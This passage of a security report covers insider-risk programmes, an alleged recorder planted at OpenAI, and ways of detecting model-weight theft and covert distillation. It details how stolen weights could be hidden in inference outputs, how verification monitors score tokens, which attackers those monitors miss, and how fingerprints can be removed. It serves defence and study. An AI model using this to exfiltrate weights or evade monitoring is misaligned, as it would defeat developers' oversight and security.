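OpenAI told Forlini that it had restricted Alfozan's access, put him on leave and taken his equipment while it coordinated with the FBI. In that account, OpenAI does not say when it imposed the restrictions. Forlini regards the 5 October visit as a continued breakdown in security, though investigators also got their clearest footage from it. A company that leaves a suspect in place to gather evidence has to make sure the suspect can do no further damage, which in this case meant removing the recorder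 first.

Officials described the arrest in terms of foreign threats and counterintelligence, but prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for a government or with stealing trade secrets. The complaint does not specify what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

His Saudi ties have come up mainly in arguments over whether he would flee. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family and said the Saudi government had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him and his family for 12 October. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered him held, questioning a letter in which the Saudi consulate offered to pay any bail the court set.

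Tse changed course on 24 November and allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

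### How an insider-risk programme works

An insider-risk programme combines checks on people with limits on what any one person can do. Vetting comes first. The employer confirms in person that the applicant matches their identity documents, then contacts former employers and universities using contact details it has found itself. This works best against false identities. It does little to detect a well-prepared candidate and cannot detect someone whom an intelligence service recruits after they are hired, so American agencies now check staff with security clearances continuously.

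Some government agencies also use polygraphs, one of the few screening methods with published estimates of error. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. Under its assumptions about accuracy, a test strict enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people, a false-positive rate of 16%. US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs.

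The next measure is least access, the rule that employees can open only what their current work requires. It limits what an insider can take and helps investigators afterwards. If 40 people could open a leaked document, investigators have 40 people to consider. According to Ding's lawyers, investigators at Google would have had thousands. The rule also applies to rooms. Constantin, relaying a *Financial Times* report, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI and separate zones for public and private meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

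Such zones also restrict visitors and contractors, who may need only a few minutes alone in a room to plant a listening device. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor in 2004 and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Australia's government has declined to confirm or deny the operation. A developer can escort visitors, record which rooms they entered and search those rooms afterwards.

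For the most sensitive actions, such as exporting a large set of files, the programme can require a second person's approval. A lone insider then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and every export has two names on it. This check fails when people approve requests from colleagues they like without reading them. The employee who scanned Ding's badge may have seen it as a harmless favour. Approvals work better if the second person comes from another team and has to write down the reason.

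Once people have access, software can compare their activity with a behavioural baseline, as in threat hunting, and flag changes such as a first upload to a personal account or a sudden interest in another team's code. It can also compare employees with others in the same job, so that a whole team working late before a launch does not set off an alarm for each member. No AI developer has published measured detection and false-positive rates for such a system. Researchers often test these tools on simulated employees, such as those in a widely used dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, because real cases are rare and companies keep them private. A good score on that data is weak evidence of how a tool would perform on a real workforce. The false-positive rate is especially important because of the base-rate problem described earlier.

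Mandatory holidays and job rotation, which banks have long used, are a simpler check. If an employee has to keep intervening to hide something, a colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice it.

Security teams sweep rooms for hardware that none of these records would show. They scan for radio signals and also have to inspect sockets, furniture and equipment by hand, since a recorder that stores sound may transmit nothing for long periods. The more often they sweep a room, the less a hidden device can collect. If a team searches a room every 14 days and somebody plants a recorder on a random day, the recorder will be there for 7 days on average before the next search. Frequent sweeps of the few rooms where executives discuss research plans are therefore worth more than an occasional sweep of the whole building.

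When someone resigns, the company should review what they opened, copied and uploaded over the preceding year. It also has to close every account and collect every device. A signed promise to delete files, like the one Google accepted from Ding, is useful in court but does not help detect theft. Former employees will still remember some of what they learned, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they may not realise that some of it is a trade secret.

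A company can give each recipient of a document a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Suppose 200 people receive a memo with 8 places where the wording can take one of two forms. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible versions, enough for everyone to have their own. If a newspaper prints an excerpt containing only 4 of those places, about 200 ÷ 2⁴, or 12 to 13, copies will match it. Even when only one copy matches, somebody else may have photographed it on the recipient's desk, so investigators need other evidence before they accuse anyone.

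Developers have begun hiring from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. These hires know how intelligence services choose and approach their targets. But they may be slower to suspect an operation by the United States or one of its allies, so a developer with customers in many countries has reason not to recruit its whole security team from one government.

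### Why research insights are harder to guard than weights

Ding took technical documents, and the recorder at OpenAI could have captured only speech. Neither case involved a copy of a model. From SL2 upwards, RAND's standards require a company to keep model weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many ways to reach them. A company can't do the same with a research insight, because the people using it have to discuss it, write it down and remember it.

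These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that obtained a year of such progress could do with one chip what had previously taken about three, if it had the engineers to apply the methods.

The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which correspond to the same attacker capacities as the five security levels for weights. Each insight level includes the measures of the levels below it and the protections of the matching weight level.

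| Level | Examples of measures affecting staff | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of important laptops | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures, security training, protection for whistleblowers | Low |
| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, behavioural monitoring, spot checks, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
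| ISL4 | Two-person access, reporting of relationships, travel rules, mandatory holidays, document variants | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work on protected insights, living quarters on site | Severe |

From ISL2 upwards, the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that few people know all of it. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so an agent hired into one can reach only that part of the research. This limits the damage but does not reveal the agent. According to the study, planted employees remain difficult to detect at ISL4, and the clearances required at ISL5 are a more direct but still imperfect defence.

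Compartments also interfere with research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams. The 20 experts consulted for the study disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted the value of soundproofed rooms and similar physical protection, while most from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. The OpenAI case gives some support to the second group, since firewalls and access controls would not have stopped a recorder behind a television. But finding the device took a search of the room, and soundproofing would have made no difference.

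### Suspicion, privacy and whistleblowers

Nationality is a poor way to detect spies, but concern about Chinese espionage easily turns into suspicion of Chinese employees. INSA's paper concentrates on China and warns about foreign scholars and visa holders. In the earlier example of a developer with 5,000 staff and 2 spies, suppose that 1,000 employees come from the suspected country and that one of the spies is among them. Investigating all 1,000 would mean suspecting 999 innocent people, a false-positive rate of 20%, and would still miss the other spy. Robert Hanssen, who spied for money, and Ana Montes, who spied out of political conviction, were two of the most damaging spies in recent American history, and both were US citizens working for the government.

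Defenders of closer scrutiny reply that some states do pressure citizens abroad and their relatives. That is a reason to ask about pressure. A company can ask everyone in a sensitive job, regardless of nationality, about outside employment, foreign funding and threats, and help those who report a threat. Questions about outside employment would have been relevant to Ding whatever country his company was in.

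The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows what can go wrong. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some cases were still in progress and some defendants lived abroad. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of the others concerned academics accused of not disclosing ties to China. When the department ended the programme, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that the programme had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

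That perception affects whether people stay. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent for a 2023 paper in *PNAS* and found that 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The respondents were volunteers, so worried scientists may be overrepresented, and those who think about leaving may not go. Still, an AI developer that drives researchers away gives its rivals those researchers' knowledge without any espionage. The perception also makes detection harder, because employees who expect suspicion are less likely to report that someone has approached them.

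Privacy limits how far an employer should look. ISL4 already includes rules on travel, relationships and social media, which affect employees' lives outside work. The allegations against Alfozan include questions typed into his wife's chatbot account, which no employer should be reading. A company can monitor its own systems and buildings thoroughly and leave the rest to police under court supervision. It can also log every search its investigators make, so that someone outside their team can check whether they are following evidence or acting on personal dislike.

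The tools that identify a spy will also identify an employee who has told a regulator about a safety problem. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comment, and that a memo he had written about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute, because the company holds most of the evidence.

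Companies can follow American trade secret law, which protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A developer can write that exception into its confidentiality agreements and prohibit the use of document variants to trace such reports. It can also route complaints to people outside the insider-risk team. Employees also need a safe way to report suspicions about colleagues, for example when a colleague's badge is in California while the colleague is in Beijing.

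## Detecting the theft of model weights

The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google fitted into a personal cloud account. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a thief who cannot carry them out of the building has to send them over the network. The time this takes is

theft time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave unnoticed.

A thief who can send out 1,000 GB a day unnoticed needs one day to steal a 1 TB model, while a thief limited to 5 GB a day needs 200 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights first shortens this time, so a developer should base its calculations on the compressed size of the file.

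A longer theft gives defenders more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection, p, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for 393 days on average, which corresponds to a p of roughly 0.25%. At that rate, a one-day theft would almost always succeed, and a 200-day theft would succeed about 60% of the time. If better threat hunting raised p to 1%, only 13% of 200-day thefts would succeed. Slowing a thief down therefore helps most when the developer is also searching its network.

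### Limits on outgoing traffic

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that developers could slow a thief down by capping the total data their inference servers send out. A cap only helps if the volume of normal traffic is roughly similar to the size of the weights, which Redwood considered reasonably likely for a company's most capable model.

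In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. The company expected to keep lowering the limits until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after a serious intrusion. It also said that having to understand how data leaves its systems had improved its detection in general. The announcement does not give the limits or any figures for missed transfers and false alarms.

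According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), employees who need access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. Investigators can compare the records of these approvals with actual transfers. A large transfer without a matching approval deserves attention even if it stays within the limit. Approvals can also prevent false alarms, for example when engineers copy a model to a new data centre.

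A developer cannot cut off a serving machine's connection entirely, because the machine has to send answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that traffic in and out of an inference provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Any limit on traffic has to be higher than the legitimate peak, and it has to cover all servers together, since 10,000 compromised servers could each send a small part of the weights at the same time.

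Images, sound and video make the problem much worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user of a text service receives about 30 kilobytes a day. Adding one image raises this to 1.5 megabytes, and half an hour of speech raises it to 30 megabytes, about 1,000 times as much as text alone. They suggest keeping the language model on different machines from those that produce and send the finished media. The machines holding the weights then send out little more than text, and the developer can set their output limit accordingly.

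A developer can lower the limit further by compressing answers before they leave the protected machines. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compress text and found that adapting the model to the subject matter roughly halved the size of the compressed text. If compression reduced 1,000 GB of daily answers to 100 GB, the developer could cut its limit tenfold, and the one-day theft would take ten days.

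Developers can also require every outgoing message to match an incoming request. An intruder then cannot send data out at will and needs an accomplice who poses as a customer to send requests. Investigators can look for evidence in the accomplice's account as well.

### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

An intruder who controls a serving machine could hide stolen data inside the answers the machine sends, a form of steganography. Simple filters can find crude attempts. One kind looks for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers, and another flags text to which a second model assigns low probability. Neither reliably catches data hidden in text that reads normally.

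Inference verification instead checks whether the model would have written this particular answer. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it gives every candidate in its vocabulary a score. In a common method of choosing between them, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers, so anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice. Rinberg and colleagues turned this into a procedure with five steps:

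1. The gateway between the serving machines and the customers records each prompt and answer, the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A random process that the intruder can neither predict nor influence selects some of the records.
3. An isolated verification server runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the answer together. It can calculate the scores for all positions at once, typically at 3 to 10 times the speed of writing an answer.
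4. The server uses the seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position, and compares it with the token that the customer received.
5. The security team investigates if the differences exceed a threshold.

The main difficulty is that uncompromised machines also produce some mismatches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. A machine that keeps only four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds 0.4 again, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers first. AI chips add up a huge quantity of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip and how many requests it is handling.

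These differences rarely matter unless two candidates are almost tied. Suppose "large" has a total of 5.312 and "big" has 5.311. A rounding difference of 0.002 could reverse the order on another machine, so a mismatch here means little. If the totals were 5.3 and 3.1, rounding would be a poor explanation for an answer containing "big".

Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of token positions, all the responses that had matched up to that point continued with the same token. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%. Most of the variation in a commercial service therefore seems to come from how the provider runs the model.

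Their method therefore estimates how likely the token was, given the seed and a realistic amount of noise, rather than treating every mismatch as suspicious. About 0.1% of honest tokens from one model still received the worst possible score, so the researchers also checked where the token ranked among the model's candidates before the random numbers were added. A token with a good score is "safe". A token with a poor score is "suspicious" if it ranked near the top, and "dangerous" if it did not.

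### How much a thief could still send

A thief can hide information only at positions where more than one token is acceptable. A position with n acceptable tokens can carry log₂ n bits, so one with two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and a free choice from the whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits. In the experiments, noise left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If each of these had two, the average would be 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.13% of the 16 bits.

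Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. In their tests of the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to send out model weights. For a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day, that is less than 5 GB, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, made the detection method slightly less effective.

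This limit does not depend on how the thief hides the data. It assumes that the thief's accomplice knows both the seed and the model's exact probabilities. That would rarely be true, so a real theft would probably take longer. But the largest model in the experiments is far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody has published the same measurements for a commercial service.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 1 in 10,000. The results section plots the trade-off between false positives and leakage but does not state which figure is right. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, a rate of 1 in 100 would put at least one false alarm in 99% of honest 500-token answers. At 1 in 10,000, the share would be about 5%, still far too many for people to investigate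 at a company that sends millions of answers a day.

Checking a sample is enough to find a large leak. If 1% of all messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The verifier still has to recognise that message, so Rinberg and colleagues also calculated that a developer would need 12,460 messages to have 100 altered ones to examine. That is a tiny fraction of a large provider's daily traffic.

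The guarantee depends on several things the developer has to secure separately:

- The verification server must run the correct code, and must not itself become a route for stealing the weights.
- The log must contain every message that leaves, exactly as the customer received it.
- The intruder must not be able to predict which messages the server will check.
- The intruder must not be able to choose the random numbers, because someone who controls them can send a message without causing any mismatch.
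- No other route, such as the timing of the answers, may carry information out.

The verification server is easier to protect than the machines it checks because it can be slow, run simple code, and send out little more than a verdict. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest having separate teams run several such servers, isolated from one another. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove much of the need to trust these servers, but producing a proof for a model of Llama 2's size takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

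A developer may want inference verification even if it considers this kind of theft unlikely, because the same comparison also finds software bugs and misconfigured servers. Rinberg and colleagues report that a closely related test could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, when a provider had switched to a cheaper, less precise version of a model.

### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each developer to decide how many odd tokens, over what period, should raise an alarm. A thief who works slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer, but a developer that applies the same test repeatedly will eventually get a false alarm from honest traffic. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 honest answers is 63%.

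*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that collects evidence over many answers and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a position where the correct token led the runner-up by at least a certain margin. It repeats this check for seven margins, starting from zero, because noise often reverses a narrow lead but seldom a wide one.

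The developer first has to calibrate the test on a system it trusts. In the experiments, the researchers used 125 honest answers to set the margins and another 125 to measure how often each event occurred without an attack. They calculated q, a cautious upper limit on that frequency.

Monitoring works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest. The evidence for each event starts at 1, and after every answer the monitor multiplies it by

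1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the bet. With q = 0.02 and λ = 25, an event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 25 × 0.98 = 25.5. A quiet answer multiplies it by 1 − 25 × 0.02 = 0.5. An event, a quiet answer and another event therefore bring the evidence to 25.5 × 0.5 × 25.5 ≈ 325.

If the server is honest and the event occurs in exactly 2% of answers, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1. The bet is fair, so the evidence does not grow on average. If the event occurs in more than 2% of answers, a well-chosen bet makes the evidence grow.

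The monitor sets λ before each answer, based on how often the event has occurred so far, and bets nothing while that rate is at or below q. A λ of 25 is the largest the test allows for q = 0.02, and it suits cases where about half of the answers show the event. If only 10% did, the best λ would be about 4. The multipliers would then be 5 and 0.92, and the evidence would typically pass 200 after about 63 answers.

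The alarm goes off when the average evidence for the seven events reaches 200. A gambler who starts with 1, never borrows and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The same bound limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. Another 0.5% covers the possibility that calibration set q too low. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1% in total, not 1% per answer or per day.

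That figure applies to one monitor, so a developer with 1,000 of them, perhaps one for each group of servers, could expect up to 10 false alarms in total. The guarantee also no longer holds if the model, the hardware, the software or the mix of prompts changes, so the developer may have to recalibrate after an update. If an intruder was already altering answers during calibration, the test will treat those alterations as normal.

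The number of calibration answers limits the test's sensitivity. Under the paper's formula, an event that never occurs in 125 honest answers still gets a q of about 5.6%, because so few answers cannot rule out a higher frequency. A q of 2% would require at least 359 answers without the event. A commercial provider could easily collect many more, so the experiments may understate how sensitive the test can be.

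### What the sequential test caught and missed

The researchers tried the test on four models. For each setting, they drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from a pool of 250. The simulated intruder knew the seed only in the harder attacks. There it could stay closer to the pattern of honest noise, but it leaked less data than in the easier attacks.

| Model | Intruder without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Intruder with the seed, 0.007 to 0.010 bits per token: sequences detected | 0.017 to 0.026 bits per token | 0.030 to 0.047 bits per token |
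|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test caught every intruder who did not know the seed and raised no alarm on any honest sequence. Keeping the seed off the machines that run the model is therefore a valuable defence in itself. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat the intruder who knows the seed as the harder case to prepare for, because they do not assume the seed would stay secret from someone who controls the whole server.

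The last two models in the table use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each token. In honest runs, about 1.7% of their tokens were mismatches, compared with about 0.5% for the other two models, and more of the mismatches occurred at wide margins. This noise makes a slow leak hard to detect. The cause may be that small rounding differences change which parts of the model are active, but the researchers present this only as a hypothesis, because four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from other differences.

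Waiting for more than 250 answers would not necessarily help, because the evidence is not expected to grow if a leak causes events no more often than q. More calibration data could lower q, and a test that also measured the size of each mismatch might detect smaller leaks. The researchers plan to work on such a test.

Stealing a whole model through undetected leaks would be very slow. Suppose a token takes up about 4 bytes, so a service sending 1,000 GB a day produces 250 billion tokens. If every answer leaked 0.03 bits per token, the total would be a little under 1 GB a day, and stealing a 1 TB model would take almost three years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced it with a better one.

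Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier three-class rule, flagging a sequence at its first "dangerous" token. When intruders lacked the seed, the rule flagged every honest sequence and no attack sequences. The altered tokens still ranked near the top of the model's candidates, so the rule classed them only as suspicious. Honest noise occasionally produced a lower-ranked token, which the rule classed as dangerous. When intruders knew the seed, the rule flagged 63% to 100% of attack sequences but also at least 98% of honest ones.

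The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues did not propose raising an alarm at a single token. Their calculation of how much a thief can send without using flagged tokens still holds. But the 200-day figure depends on the developer acting on those flags, which is impractical if honest traffic constantly triggers them.

Commercial services may be noisier than either experiment suggests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues generated answers one at a time, but a busy server processes many requests together. Rinberg and colleagues identify the changing number of simultaneous requests as the most common source of numerical noise. A developer would have to measure the noise on its own servers to know what the test would catch there.

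### What traffic monitoring cannot see

A leak too slow to carry a whole model can still carry a small secret, such as an encryption key. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only its key to read them. The developer can keep such keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them, and replace the keys regularly.

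A backup of the weights may never pass through a serving machine. Someone could steal it from a storage provider, a developer's workstation or a machine used for fine-tuning, and checking the answers sent to customers would not reveal the theft. Detection then depends on logs of who read or restored each copy. Analysts can match each log entry to a reason, as they do with file reads in a training cluster, because restoring a backup should correspond to a planned test or a known failure.

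A compromised verifier is more dangerous than no verifier, because it would report that everything is fine. The developer can test for this by occasionally inserting altered answers into the records and checking whether the verifier flags them. The people who run the verifier should not know which answers were altered. An incomplete log would be just as misleading, so a separate network device can check it by counting the data leaving the data centre. If the device counts 1,050 GB on a day when the log and known overheads account for only 1,000 GB, the security team needs to explain the other 50 GB.

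Inference verification also cannot detect distillation, because a customer who trains a rival model on the answers needs only honest ones.

### Recognising a stolen model afterwards

If all of these checks fail, the developer may still recognise its model, but only if the thief releases it or offers it to customers. Outsiders cannot examine a model that an intelligence service runs on its own isolated machines.

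A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately adds to the weights. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model, which together encoded 128 bits recording where and when that copy was made. Adding the mark took about a tenth of a second. They then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and error correction recovered the whole message. A different mark in each copy would show investigators which copy the thief took, like the document variants used to trace leaks. The researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark, and 1.2 million tokens is very little training by industry standards.

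In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called miqu-70b, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older model, and said that the copy was watermarked.

A fingerprint here means any feature that identifies a model, whether or not the developer put it there. Models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while a copy stays close to the original even after some further training. If investigators can obtain the suspect's weights, they can compare them directly with the original's, though the result can still be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied that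 it had built its model on another company's. A high correlation is meaningful only if investigators know how high it gets between models that are certainly unrelated.

If the suspect model is available only as a service, investigators have to rely on its answers. The developer can train its own model to give an unlikely reply to a secret question, then ask the suspect model that question. An accidental quirk can serve the same purpose. In 2024 a team from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest noticed that a model that Stanford students had presented as new could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, and made the same mistakes as the team's own model. The team had labelled the images of the slips itself and never published them. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model. The Chinese team had openly released its model's weights, so this was not a theft of secret weights,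 but the same kind of evidence could identify a stolen model.

One matching reply is weak evidence when investigators test many models. Suppose a developer has 10 secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected reply to each. Among 1,000 unrelated models, about 10 would match at least once by chance. Requiring at least two matches would reduce the expected number to about 0.05, if the questions are independent.

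Fingerprints are also seriously vulnerable to deliberate removal. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues defeated ten recently proposed schemes while keeping the models useful, so a missing fingerprint does not rule out theft. Nor does matching behaviour prove that the weights were stolen, because a model trained on the original's answers may have learned the same behaviour.

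## Detecting covert copying of a model through its public service

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It can copy part of the teacher's ability without access to its weights. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, whereas a student mainly learns the skills its makers asked the teacher about. Those makers also need chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from.

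Because distillation needs neither a break-in nor altered answers, the evidence lies in who the customers are and what they ask.

### Ordinary and covert distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for doing so. The practice is not illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. However, OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' answers to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission. Some researchers distil openly. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model to assemble 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

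A campaign becomes covert when the customer hides who it is or how much it is collecting. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, so a laboratory there has to use an intermediary. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market in which dealers register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. Proxy services known as transfer stations pass customers' requests through these accounts, which hides their origin. Customers may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some dealers use free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people or sell records of their customers' conversations.

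Many of those customers are students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who just want to use the model. A false name or a proxy address is therefore good evidence that someone is evading the access rules, but weak evidence of distillation.

### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

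| Company accused | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
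| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the network address and the software that sent it. Anthropic was highly confident in all three attributions and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors. However, it published no account records or addresses, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic caught the alleged MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

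Earlier that month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model show its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. The range of questions suggested that somebody wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name the culprits, but it attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state hacking groups. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models.

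In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also conceded that the resulting models do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The memorandum gave the developers' claims official backing, but it named no companies, so nobody could check its accusation against a particular case.

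In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. By September, it had accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

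On 8 September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and listed the versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that they said the companies had targeted. The Chinese government had rejected such accusations in July.

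The advisory is far more specific than the memorandum but not fully independent of the developers, since it repeats, for instance, the detail about MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. The agencies also linked DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models. Several of the listed teacher models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the first versions of V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025), so their answers could only have helped with later updates.

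### Signals that connect accounts

The alleged Alibaba campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Some accounts were probably much more active than others, but a limit on each account could still miss most of such a campaign. Providers therefore look for features that connect accounts.

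Shared payment cards, similar registration details and common network addresses are the simplest signs that accounts belong to the same group. Timing can also reveal a group. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts sending identical patterns of traffic with coordinated timing, as if a program were distributing work among them. The American agencies suggest watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, since ordinary customers tend to build up gradually, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price.

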